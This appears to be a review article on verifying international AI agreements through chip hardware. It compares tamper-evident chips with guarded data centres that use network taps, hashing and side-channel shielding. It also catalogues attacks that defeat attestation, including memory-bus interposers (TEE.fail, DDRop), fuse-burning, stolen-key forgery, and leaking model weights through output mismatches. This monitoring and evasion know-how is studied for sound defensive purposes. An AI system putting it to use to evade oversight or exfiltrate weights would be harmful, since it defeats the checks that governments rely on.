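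The inspector then reads the log. In Shavit's design, the chip either stores the hashes in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs each one and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The log could still look clean if the owner ran different firmware for months and installed the approved version the night before the inspection. To prevent this, the chip may have to attest remotely, well before the inspection, that it has the right firmware.

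Finally, the inspector checks whether anyone has physically tampered with the logging mechanism, including the hardware that authenticates the firmware. The second and third premises are about this step, but Shavit gives it a single sentence and doesn't say which instruments to use or which marks to look for. Shavit also expects one inspector to verify at least 1,000 chips a year, which leaves less than two hours per chip over 220 working days. An inspector could examine a seal and the outside of the package in that time, but could hardly take a chip apart layer by layer. Doing so would also destroy the owner's chip.

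The inspector also needs to know what an untouched chip looks like. If the verifier trusts the manufacturer, reference images or an intact chip from the same batch may be enough. In an agreement between rival states, the verifier may not trust the manufacturer. A chip could have left the factory with a backdoor, and even a perfect inspection for damage could miss it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that inspectors take apart and scan a random sample of chips and compare them with a design that the parties have disclosed.

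In a 2023 report, Baker is optimistic about such inspections because the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. However, nuclear inspectors mostly count and measure things, and Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers no obvious model for verifying how someone uses computer hardware. Baker also says stakeholders still need to develop secure, private and affordable ways to inspect chips.

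### Visiting the chip or moving it

The inspector can go to the chip, or the owner can send it to a neutral site. Shavit thinks a visit may be cheaper when several of the selected chips are in the same building. Sending chips away is practical because AI chips generally sit in servers that are easy to remove, and the owner can take out the storage drives first. An owner worried about spies may prefer sending chips out to letting foreign inspectors into the data centre.

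An inspector who visits sees the chip where it operates, and has a chance of finding an interposer between the processor and its memory, or equipment connected to the server that shouldn't be there. If the owner instead ships the server to the inspector, the owner could remove both first. Shipping also gives the owner time alone with the chip after learning that the verifier has selected it, and disturbs any seal that joins the server to its rack.

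A neutral site can have large microscopes and X-ray machines that an inspector can't carry through a data centre. The two sides can also agree on the equipment in advance and watch each other use it. An inspector could combine the advantages of on-site and off-site inspection by visiting the data centre, recording how the server is installed, sealing it, and then sending it to the neutral site. Baker suggests keeping chips under video surveillance in transit, which would make them harder to swap.

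States have accepted intrusive visits before. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected country accompany the inspectors at all times. This protects secrets, but it also lets that country learn what the inspectors look at.

Avellar and Grunewald include a version of the transport option in their list of ways to verify AI chip exports. The verifier would ask a customer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, to check that the customer still has them. They rate this as highly effective and somewhat less invasive than an on-site inspection, but nobody currently uses it to enforce export controls. The verifier could also examine the returned chips for tampering.

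### Why evidence can be cheaper than resistance

If the hardware only resists tampering, the attacker is finished once the attack works. With tamper-evident hardware, a covert adversary also has to make the device look untouched. The cost of freeing $n$ chips from their restrictions then rises from $F + nc$ to

$$F' + n(c + r)$$

where $r$ is the cost of restoring each chip's appearance, and $F'$ is larger than $F$ because the attacker has to develop a method of restoration as well as a method of attack. The attacker may not know what the inspectors will look for, or what instruments they will have next year.

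The restoration also has to be very reliable. If it leaves a visible mark on 1% of chips, an owner who has altered 5,000 of them has about 50 that could reveal the tampering. An inspector who finds one convincing mark may expose the whole operation, whereas an attacker who triggers a self-destruct mechanism loses only one chip. An overt adversary has no reason to restore anything, so $r$ is zero.

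The defender's task is simpler when tampering only has to be visible at a later inspection. A seal doesn't have to detect an attack in progress, so it needs no battery during storage and shipping, no circuit that reacts before the attacker reaches the keys, and no capacitors or nanothermite. Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures could be quicker and easier to build for this reason. They estimate that adapting existing methods to AI accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and want a design that data centres could deploy within one to three years, compared with their estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for protection built into the chip. A seal across a server lid also avoids most of the cooling problem, since the heat doesn't have to pass through it.

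Mistakes also do less damage with later inspection. A false alarm turns a self-destructing accelerator into scrap, whereas a verifier who finds a suspicious scratch can ask for an explanation. Baker and colleagues list further steps for ambiguous findings, including a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the cluster, and a partial penalty.

Inspections need staff, so running costs offset some of the savings. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting chips below that of IAEA inspections, or at most ten times higher. Repairs add to the burden. Petrie and Aarne mention that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. Not every fault requires someone to open a server, but technicians in a large data centre will often have a good reason to break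 a seal. If they can do so unsupervised, an attacker can pose as a technician. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the design to include rules for maintenance access, and they want an outside team to try to defeat it.

An enclosure based on a PUF could reduce the number of visits. Damaging the walls would corrupt the key that the device derives from them, so the chip could no longer sign attestations, and the verifier would notice over the network. But Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and that an attacker might read the key while the device is using it.

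### How later proposals use the idea

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends adding protection in stages. The first stage is firmware updates that would tie an exported chip to an operating licence. Tamper-evidence is the "promising and relatively feasible next step", and could be sufficient where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing to reduce the need for inspections.

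CNAS wants attempts at tampering to leave "indelible" evidence, which is a stricter requirement than ISO/IEC's definition. It estimates that the leading chip firms could develop its proposed hardware in 18 months to four years, with tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing as the main technical difficulty. The estimate covers both, so it doesn't show how much sooner tamper-evidence alone could be ready.

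Petrie and Aarne go further and make a tamper-evident enclosure the first project in their development plan. Tamper-resistance is a lower priority, partly because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their model weights from theft. In their view, verification only requires that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices undetected. A few altered chips would not matter much, since nobody can train a frontier model on so few.

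They also consider how many people a cheat would need. A company would probably confine the secret to a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's scheme to cheat on emissions tests. A state could involve hundreds of specialists. It might also help design the enclosure and leave in a weakness, such as a vulnerability to a particular kind of laser attack. It would then know before anyone else how to get in without leaving a mark.

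Baker and colleagues say that if AI chips are to help verify their own use, secure boot must be "at least tamper-evident", meaning impractical to disable or undermine discreetly. They want random inspections unless secure boot is also tamper-proof. The requirement covers both physical and digital tampering, including switching secure boot off where the manufacturer made it optional. The chip's owner must also be unable to read or overwrite its private key without leaving evidence.

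That is a much higher standard than Shavit's second premise, that most attacks leave damage. A chip meets the standard only if every practical way of reading the key leaves damage. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generations of AI chips are secure enough. They expect that, without a major effort, these chips will have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Owners could exploit some of these flaws without opening the package.

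Baker and colleagues suggest instead that separate devices could record the data passing between AI chips, or measure the chips' power use. Inspectors would routinely examine a random sample of the tamper-evident enclosures around these devices. A monitoring device can be much simpler than an AI accelerator, and both sides can study its design beforehand. It would also be easier to seal, since it wouldn't have to get rid of a kilowatt of heat. Baker and colleagues would still prefer tamper-proof devices but do not require them.

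The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it may seem, partly because the researchers comment on one another's drafts. Shavit thanks Baker, and Baker and colleagues thank both Shavit and Aarne. Baker and colleagues relied on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and Petrie and Aarne still list attempts to break a tamper-evident enclosure for accelerators as future work.

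By 2026, some researchers explicitly preferred tamper-evidence as a standard. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and argues that they should aim for tamper-evident assurance similar to the IAEA's, instead of absolute tamper-proofing. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. For counting a chip's computation in hardware, Ansari still quotes a development time of 18 months to four years, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

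Verifiers could use more modest methods sooner. Avellar and Grunewald found ten that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. These establish where chips are, who has them and what the customer uses them for. An inspector who follows their steps for a site visit can confirm that a working chip with the right serial number is in the right building, but the steps do not include examining the hardware that authenticates the chip's firmware.

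## The case for guarding the hardware instead of relying on it

A verifier could also watch the building that houses the chips, record the data going in and out, and check the records against what the owner says the chips were doing. This would avoid relying on the chips to report on themselves. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes such a system for an agreement between rival states. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

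Cankaya considers seals and PUFs helpful layers of defence but would not rely on them alone. The problem of full assurance against a highly capable adversary is "unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)", because the defender does not know everything the adversary can do. Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will watch the verification equipment for as long as it is in use.

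Cankaya wants researchers to put much less effort into AI chips that two rival states can both trust. Each state would instead use devices that it trusts itself, and check the other's output. This is an informed opinion that nobody has tested. Cankaya bases it on research experience and conversations with security experts, and published the paper as a working draft to attract corrections. It has some historical support. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear agreement could trust, and by Cankaya's account they failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

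### What to watch and what to inspect

Cankaya sorts the contents of a data centre by how far a party can rely on them:

| Watch continuously | Inspect occasionally, in random samples | Never trust, even after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters or leaves, and which devices they handle | Analogue parts that the system depends on, including those that control where data can flow | Any chip that processes information, unless the party relying on it made and assembled it at home |
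| Suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers | Whether the verifier's sensors behave as specified | Any software that the relying party did not write at home, unless someone can prove mathematically that it is correct |
| The cabling of the verifier's equipment | Who made each device used for verification | |
| The perimeter of the site | Seals, if there are any | |

In Shavit's scheme, an inspector looks for damage to a chip's logging hardware, and if the inspector finds none, the verifier believes the log. Cankaya thinks no inspection could justify that belief, since a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Inspectors still have to check that a cable runs where the plan shows it, that a box is the one the verifier delivered, and that a part which should contain no electronics contains none, but these checks are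 simpler.

The most important of these parts is the passive optical splitter. Data centres send much of their data through glass fibres as pulses of light. Manufacturers make the simplest kind of splitter by fusing the cores of two or more fibres, so that light entering through one leaves through several. Cankaya calls this "glass touching glass", and an inspector can check it with a microscope. If a part needs a more destructive test, staff should be able to replace it quickly, so that inspectors can take it to a laboratory at short notice.

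### Recording the traffic

The system isolates a group of AI chips so that they can communicate with the outside only through monitored links. For inference, which means running a finished model for its users, the group can be a pod of a few hundred chips. Suppose a customer sends the model a question:

1. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, receives the question and later the answer, mixed with everything else on the link.
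2. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets. Its logic is fixed in the circuit, so it has no software for an attacker to change.
3. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier through a separate fibre. A splitter on this fibre gives the owner the same signal. The owner computes the hashes independently and confirms that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. The owner keeps the full traffic and a list of what each part of it contains.

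If $m_i$ is the $i$-th group of packets, the verifier receives only

$$h_i = H(m_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. The hash is a commitment: it doesn't show the verifier the data, but the owner cannot later produce different data that give the same hash.

The owner may still suspect the verifier's tap of hiding stolen secrets in the timing or colour of the light pulses, so the hashes pass through a device of the owner's that converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then retransmits it on its own schedule. The verifier may in turn suspect this device of altering the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the tap for comparison. The tap also sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side records when each hash arrives.

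Packets also have header fields that a sender can fill with arbitrary numbers, and the owner could use these to smuggle data out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that overwrites the fields with random numbers. Neither side may choose these numbers, so the owner's device commits to a number $a$ and the verifier's to a number $b$. Both then reveal them, and the gateway uses

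$$r = a \oplus b$$

which combines the two numbers bit by bit. Neither side can steer $r$, because each has to commit before seeing the other's number.

### Challenging the owner later

At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The data stay in the data centre, where the owner feeds them into an isolated group of at least three computers built from separate supply chains. The owner, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. Each computer checks the data against the hash, reassembles the customer's question and runs the model again to see whether it gives the recorded answer. It then screens the work for forbidden uses. No result leaves until the computers' results match, and a clean result can be just the hashes the verifier picked.

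Re-running a large model takes a powerful chip, which neither side may be able to trust. In Cankaya's solution, a small trusted computer gives an ordinary AI chip the inputs but withholds the answer that the owner claimed. Without that answer to copy, even a sabotaged chip has to do the calculation.

The owner fails the challenge if it cannot produce data that match a hash. If the new answer differs from the recorded one, either the records are false or something has malfunctioned, and the two sides have to investigate. They also investigate if the three computers disagree.

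The verifier needs few challenges. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of total traffic.

### What the design gains

The biggest gain is that the system works with existing AI chips. Cankaya wants a design that states could build from parts suppliers already make and deploy within weeks or months, instead of waiting years for new chips with built-in protection. Cankaya expects acceptance to depend on the system costing less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

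Many attacks on chips also become less useful. An owner who copies an attestation key gains little if the verifier doesn't rely on attestations. An owner who replaced the firmware on every chip would still have to account for the traffic. If the owner disabled the taps, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped, so the owner would have to make the taps send false hashes that survive later challenges. Cankaya concedes that a state could practise on a replica until an attack was reliable, but the state would then have to get past all the layers of defence at once.

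A tap at the edge of the pod prevents the owner from secretly getting results out, according to Cankaya and colleagues, but it does not prevent forbidden computation inside. A hidden training run could therefore continue if the owner expected to find a way to get the finished model out. As an extra check, the verifier could fill the pod's memory with random data and demand random pieces of it back within a time limit. A chip that has to store the random data has no room for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for the built-in drives.

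In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar boundary, which they call a digital perimeter. They warn that a verifier who can inspect all the data crossing it may still not know what the data mean, because an owner might hide a message in digits that look like noise.

### What it costs

Guarding the hardware requires someone to be with it, or at least watching it, all the time. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to do most of their work when the equipment is installed and to return for repairs, upgrades and random checks, with sensors monitoring it between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements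 About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, provided the states let them in.

The verifier also has to block every channel that bypasses the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys how a server with hidden hardware could communicate without its official cables. Researchers have used ordinary memory chips as a radio transmitter, sending 300,000 bits per second at close range and 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete. Others have used ultrasound to send 17 million bits per second through a steel block. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

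MIRI does not propose to eliminate all of this leakage. It would tolerate a few thousand bits per second, since at 5,000 bits per second a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate of a channel as

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

where $B$ is the range of frequencies available, $S$ the strength of the signal and $N$ that of the noise. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal walls and filters, and add noise with jammers. To hold a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. Some existing shielded enclosures weaken radio signals far more than that, but AI racks need openings for air, power and fibres.

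MIRI estimates that the enclosure parts for a unit of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. These figures come from a three-week survey, and the design still needs a prototype and attempts to defeat it. Guards and inspections are likely to cost more than the enclosures. If inspectors took apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters, they could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time.

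The largest leak may be through the monitored link itself. When a checker re-runs a model, small differences in rounding can change the output, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches, and the owner can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden channel could carry

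$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40 \text{ million bits per second}$$

In this worst case, a one-terabyte model could leak in under three days, at thousands of times the rate that MIRI would allow through the walls. The best remedy is to reproduce the output exactly. Cankaya argues that a checker can do this if the owner logs details such as the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together.

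A commenter on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that making every program exactly repeatable would slow honest work and drive it to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that inference software is mostly repeatable already. The commenter accepted this but thought training would be harder. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready, which leaves a large gap for any agreement meant mainly to limit training. The gateway was also only a design when Cankaya and colleagues published it, though they expected that a small team could build a demonstration within a few months.

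A failed check is hard to interpret because the cause may be cheating, a faulty program or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If an owner can always blame a malfunction, the system deters less cheating, but Cankaya also warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate failures, and the draft does not specify a procedure.

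Finally, guards can only protect sites that the verifier knows about. Another commenter pointed out that a government and its companies could build a secret data centre, and Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem outside the scope of the design. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping a group of chips outside monitored facilities if it was more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and their intelligence services.

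### The cameras need protection too

A camera in the owner's data centre is within reach of the party it monitors. The owner might replace it or feed old footage into its cable. If the camera signs its pictures to show they are genuine, it has to hold a secret key, so the verifier is again relying on a key inside hardware that the owner can reach.

Guarding the hardware still depends on tamper-evidence, but for the cameras and the facility instead of the hardware itself, and supporters of guarding accept this. MIRI begins its list of defences by noting that the defences themselves need protection against tampering, and its solutions include tamper-evident cameras. Harack and colleagues would make the whole facility tamper-evident with overlapping cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research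 organisation FAR.AI, combines attestation across a data centre with tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

The cameras that guard AI chips are easier to protect than the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates checking chips for tampering as easy if they have good tamper-evidence, and a camera should be easier to seal than an AI accelerator because it gives off little heat. The verifier can also design and build the camera itself. MIRI suggests embedding the electronics of the verifier's equipment in transparent resin full of reflective particles, whose positions the inspectors record in advance. The resin protects only against tampering after manufacture. Inspectors can also take a camera away and cut it open without destroying an expensive AI chip, and the cameras can film one another.

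Some of this hardware is still complex. A network tap needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and Cankaya says that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years even when only one state has to trust them. Baker and colleagues add that purpose-built security devices also have a poor record, although their makers can at least put security before performance. The verifier might need a tap or sensor for every AI chip to get the greatest precision, which would mean making and installing millions. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

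The owner also has to worry about these devices, since a sensor could hide equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs, and that the owner scan the devices and take some of them apart. Cankaya would let the sensors that detect stray signals send the verifier only an alarm. The verifier would then need another way to know that a silent sensor was still working, such as the regular "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne propose for accelerators.

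Guards and inspectors can be bribed or threatened, so Cankaya would use teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. The teams would also have to oversee the installation of the taps, because an owner who can interfere with a tap before the guards arrive may not need to tamper with it afterwards. Cankaya lists installing the taps securely and supplying them with power among the unsolved problems.

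## Which physical attacks leave marks

Shavit's scheme for later inspections depends on the premise that most hardware attacks physically damage the chip. One way to test this is to ask, for each known class of attack, what it alters, whether the owner can undo the change before an inspector arrives, and where the inspector would have to look.

### Attacks on the chip and the board

Circuit editing best fits the premise that physical attacks leave marks. The attacker opens the package, exposes the wiring and uses a focused ion beam to cut a connection or add one. Nobody can put the removed material back as it was, and the added metal usually differs from the copper in the factory's wiring. An edit that disables a usage counter also has to stay in place for as long as the owner wants the counter disabled.

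Microprobing leaves less evidence in the circuit because the attacker removes the probe afterwards. But the attacker must still open the package and pierce the hard layer that protects the wires. An inspector might notice either attack on the outside of the package or in an X-ray image, but finding one cut wire in a chip with billions of transistors takes far more work.

Laser and optical attacks do not touch a chip's wires. A laser can disrupt a calculation, or its reflection can reveal what the transistors are doing, but normally neither effect outlasts the attack. The main trace is the opened package, and some attackers don't have to open one. Manufacturers mount large chips face down, and on many data-centre accelerators the cooler presses directly on the bare back of the silicon. In 2017 Shahin Tajik and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used a laser to read protected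 design data from a reconfigurable chip through its back, without preparing the silicon. An owner who did the same to an accelerator might leave only disturbed thermal paste and marks on a few screws, which a technician replacing a cooler would also leave. The attack would be harder on an accelerator than on the chip in Berlin, because an accelerator under load soon overheats with its cooler off.

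In a fault attack, the attacker briefly disturbs a chip's voltage or its clock, the regular pulse that times its operations, to cause an error the attacker can exploit. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how Robert Buhren and colleagues attacked AMD's server processors by interfering with the line that controls their voltage. The processors failed to reject unsigned firmware at start-up, so the researchers could run their own firmware and extract the secrets behind the attestation keys. The attack worked on three generations of chips. A brief dip in voltage leaves no mark in the silicon, but the attacker may have to solder wires to the board. Shen and Qin note that fault attacks also typically require opening the server's case, so inspecting a seal on the lid could reveal more than inspecting the processor.

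Measuring a chip's power consumption or radio emissions does not alter the chip. The attacker may need a sensor on the board or only an antenna nearby. Some of these attacks need no equipment. Shen and Qin cite researchers who extracted cryptographic secrets by using software to read a processor's own performance counters and power monitor.

An attacker can also replace or alter a component next to the chip. In the BadRAM attack of 2024, researchers changed the configuration data on a memory module so that it reported twice its real capacity, which gave them a second route to protected memory. An inspector would find the change by comparing the configuration data with the module's specification, unless the owner has already restored the original data. A replacement part left in place is easier to detect, since it may have a different serial number or fresh solder around it.

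| Attack | What it alters | What can remain afterwards | Where an inspector could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit editing | Wires inside the chip | Cut or added connections, an opened package | Package, X-ray images, then the chip's layers |
| Microprobing | The package and the layer over the wires | An opened package, small holes | Package, X-ray images, then the chip's surface |
| Laser or optical attack | The package, or only the cooler if the silicon is bare | An opened package or disturbed thermal paste | Package, seal on the cooler |
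| Voltage or clock fault | Nothing lasting in the chip, sometimes the board | Solder or scratches on the board, or nothing | Board, compared with earlier photographs; seal on the lid |
| Power or radio measurement | Nothing in the chip | Often nothing | Seal on the lid, records of who entered |
| Interposer on the memory | Nothing in the processor | The interposer, if the owner has left it in | Memory slots and their seals |
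| Replaced component | A part next to the chip | The new part, unless the owner has swapped it back | Serial numbers, solder, stored settings |
| Altered firmware | The contents of a storage chip | The altered contents, until the owner restores them | Direct readout of the storage chip |
| Software exploit | Usually nothing lasting, sometimes fuses | Often nothing, but burnt fuses stay burnt | Fuse settings, tests with known firmware |

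The premise therefore holds for attacks that cut into the chip. If other attacks leave a lasting trace, it is usually on the surrounding server, which Shavit barely mentions in the argument.

### The memory-bus attacks

The memory bus carries data between a processor and its memory modules, which plug into slots on the server's main board. A processor with a TEE encrypts the data before sending it across. An attacker who fits an interposer between a module and its slot can record the encrypted traffic or interfere with it. Three attacks published in 2025 showed that the equipment costs much less than the roughly $170,000 estimated in earlier work.

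WireTap used an interposer that read memory traffic without changing it. It targeted Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects part of a program, on servers with older DDR4 memory. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM used an interposer that redirected one memory address to another, which gave read and write access to protected memory. This interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the university where most of the team worked.

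*TEE.fail* extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX, the Intel TEE that protects a whole virtual machine (a software environment that behaves like a separate computer). Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the TEE.fail set-up for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which the owner of a data centre already has.

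The attack works because the encryption is deterministic. If the processor writes data $m$ to address $a$ under key $k$, the memory module receives

$$c = E_k(a, m)$$

and the same data at the same address always give the same $c$. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still see when a value repeats. While the processor was making a signature, it looked up numbers in a table, and the pattern of repeats showed which ones. From this, Chuang and colleagues worked out the secret signing key. One signing operation was enough.

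Intel certifies one key per machine, and Chuang and colleagues extracted it. That key is used to certify the keys that sign individual attestations, so with a copy they could create their own attestation keys and sign reports about any software running on any processor. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so it was not missing a security update.

They then attacked Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends the protection of a TEE to AI accelerators. Having already forged the server's attestation, they presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed the check while running with no TEE protection. The attack didn't require tampering with an Nvidia chip, so an inspector could take the accelerator apart layer by layer and find nothing wrong.

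None of the three attacks requires changing the processor. The interposer touches only the memory module and its slot, and the rest happens in software that the owner controls. Once the owner has removed the interposer and reinstalled the operating system, the processor is in its original package with its original circuits and firmware. An inspector might find a broken seal, scratched contacts in a memory slot, or a gap in the records while the server was switched off, but honest technicians also cause all of these when they replace a faulty module.

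De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the people behind Battering RAM, published another attack, *DDRop*, in September. The parts for their interposer cost $159, not counting development and assembly. They point out that earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. Theirs runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. It makes selected writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data as if they were current. Encryption does not prevent this, because old data still decrypt correctly.

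DDRop does not require a stolen key. De Meulemeester and colleagues started a virtual machine with software of their choice and overwrote the stored measurement of its initial contents. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. In another experiment, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original data, leaving its attestation status unchanged. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated the second result only in TDX's default mode.

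An inspector is more likely to detect DDRop than TEE.fail. As demonstrated, DDRop requires the interposer to be in the slot whenever the owner starts another falsely measured machine, so an inspector who arrives without warning and opens the server may find it. After a TEE.fail attack, the owner still has the key and can discard the interposer.

### Intel's and AMD's position

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as flaws in its products. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel had said so in 2021 and did not plan to register a vulnerability. Its later announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), left this position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states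 that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its TEE for virtual machines.

The position makes sense for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and trusts its guards. But Chuang and colleagues found that several blockchain projects used TEEs to avoid trusting whoever operated the machine, and a verifier of AI chips would use them for the same reason.

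In 2026 Intel introduced the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. It is not a repair, but it lets customers confirm that a machine belongs to the cloud company they hired. Every Intel server with a TEE has an identifier that also appears in its attestations, and customers can look for an endorsement that matches it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format for the endorsements. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers.

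A customer can use such an endorsement to check whose building the machine is in, and therefore whether a stranger could have fitted an interposer. It is little help to a verifier who suspects the owner. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a similar mechanism that also covers AMD and Arm processors, and explicitly excludes from its threat model attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines.

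### Altering a chip and stealing its key

An owner who cheats by altering firmware or circuits has to keep the alteration in place while cheating, so an inspector who arrives during that time and looks in the right place can find it. Some alterations, such as a cut wire, are permanent, but the owner can reverse others, such as a rewritten storage chip, after learning that an inspector is coming.

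After stealing a chip's key, the owner doesn't need to leave any modification in the chip. It still holds the key and can still run the approved firmware. If an inspector takes it to a laboratory, disconnects it from every network and sends it a fresh random number, it will return a correct signature. The signature shows that the chip has the key, but no test of the chip can show that nobody else has it.

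An owner who has copied a server's signing key can forge its reports on a different machine. Suppose the owner copies the key from server A and leaves A running approved work in a rack that inspectors may visit. Server B, in another building, runs the forbidden training and signs its reports with A's key. If the verifier checks only that a genuine Intel machine signed the reports, B passes. The inspector can examine A as often as they like and will find nothing wrong. This also undermines any estimate of how many chips the verifier must inspect, since such estimates assume that a compromised chip looks different from an uncompromised one.

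An owner can also use a stolen key to hide altered firmware. Shavit relies on attestations made well before an inspection to catch an owner who reinstalls the approved firmware at the last minute, but an owner with a copy of the key can forge those attestations. The inspector would then find the right firmware, an undamaged chip and months of attestations that pass verification. Unless a seal or camera covered the period when the owner copied the key, the inspector may never find physical evidence of the forgery.

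Baker and colleagues set the standard that nobody can read a chip's key without leaving evidence. This standard has to cover attacks that take less than an hour and involve only the parts around the chip.

### Attacks through software alone

The owner may not need to open the server either. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that changes the processor's internal routing, so that data the security controller sends to memory goes instead to a device under the attacker's control. The controller's start-up checks still pass, but important memory protections are never set up, and the attacker can forge valid attestation reports. The processor sets this routing again each time it starts, so the change itself does not survive a restart. *SKYFALL* describes another software attack, which recovers protected virtual machines' data from an AMD processor's cache, the small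 memory inside the chip, without needing to alter the hardware.

Shen and Qin's own attack is more unusual, because it needs only software and still leaves a permanent physical change. Its target is the root secret that AMD burns into the fuses of its EPYC Milan server processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret through a chain of hashes. In simplified form,

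$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

where $s_{255}$ is the root secret and $v$ is a firmware version number. Firmware of version $v$ receives $s_v$. It can calculate the secrets of older versions but not those of newer ones, since nobody can practicably run the hash backwards. If an attacker steals a key through a flaw in old firmware, AMD can release an update with a higher number, and verifiers can refuse reports from the old version.

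Someone who knows $s_{255}$ can calculate every secret in the chain. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the processor's security controller through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD had protected the secret fuses against reading but not against writing, and Shen and Qin found two ways to obtain the root secret by burning fuses. With it, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that don't exist yet. When they reported the problem with the fuses, an AMD expert replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on an earlier, public vulnerability.

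Burning a fuse is permanent. One of the two methods installs the attacker's own public key in the chip, which an inspector could find by reading the fuse settings with AMD's help. The other leaves every bit of the stored secret set to one, so the chip can no longer derive the key that AMD certified. The owner could hide this by running firmware that signs with a saved copy of the old secret. An inspector would have to start the chip with their own firmware and check whether it still produced a signature that matched AMD's certificate.

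Knowing whether an attack is physical or software-based does not tell a verifier whether it will leave marks. Installing an interposer requires opening the server but can leave the processor untouched, while a software attack can permanently change the silicon by burning fuses. Most published software attacks do not burn fuses, so a verifier cannot count on finding that evidence.

An attacker who could break the signature scheme itself could forge signatures without access to the chip, so no inspection of the hardware could reveal the forgery.

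### Extending what inspection can cover

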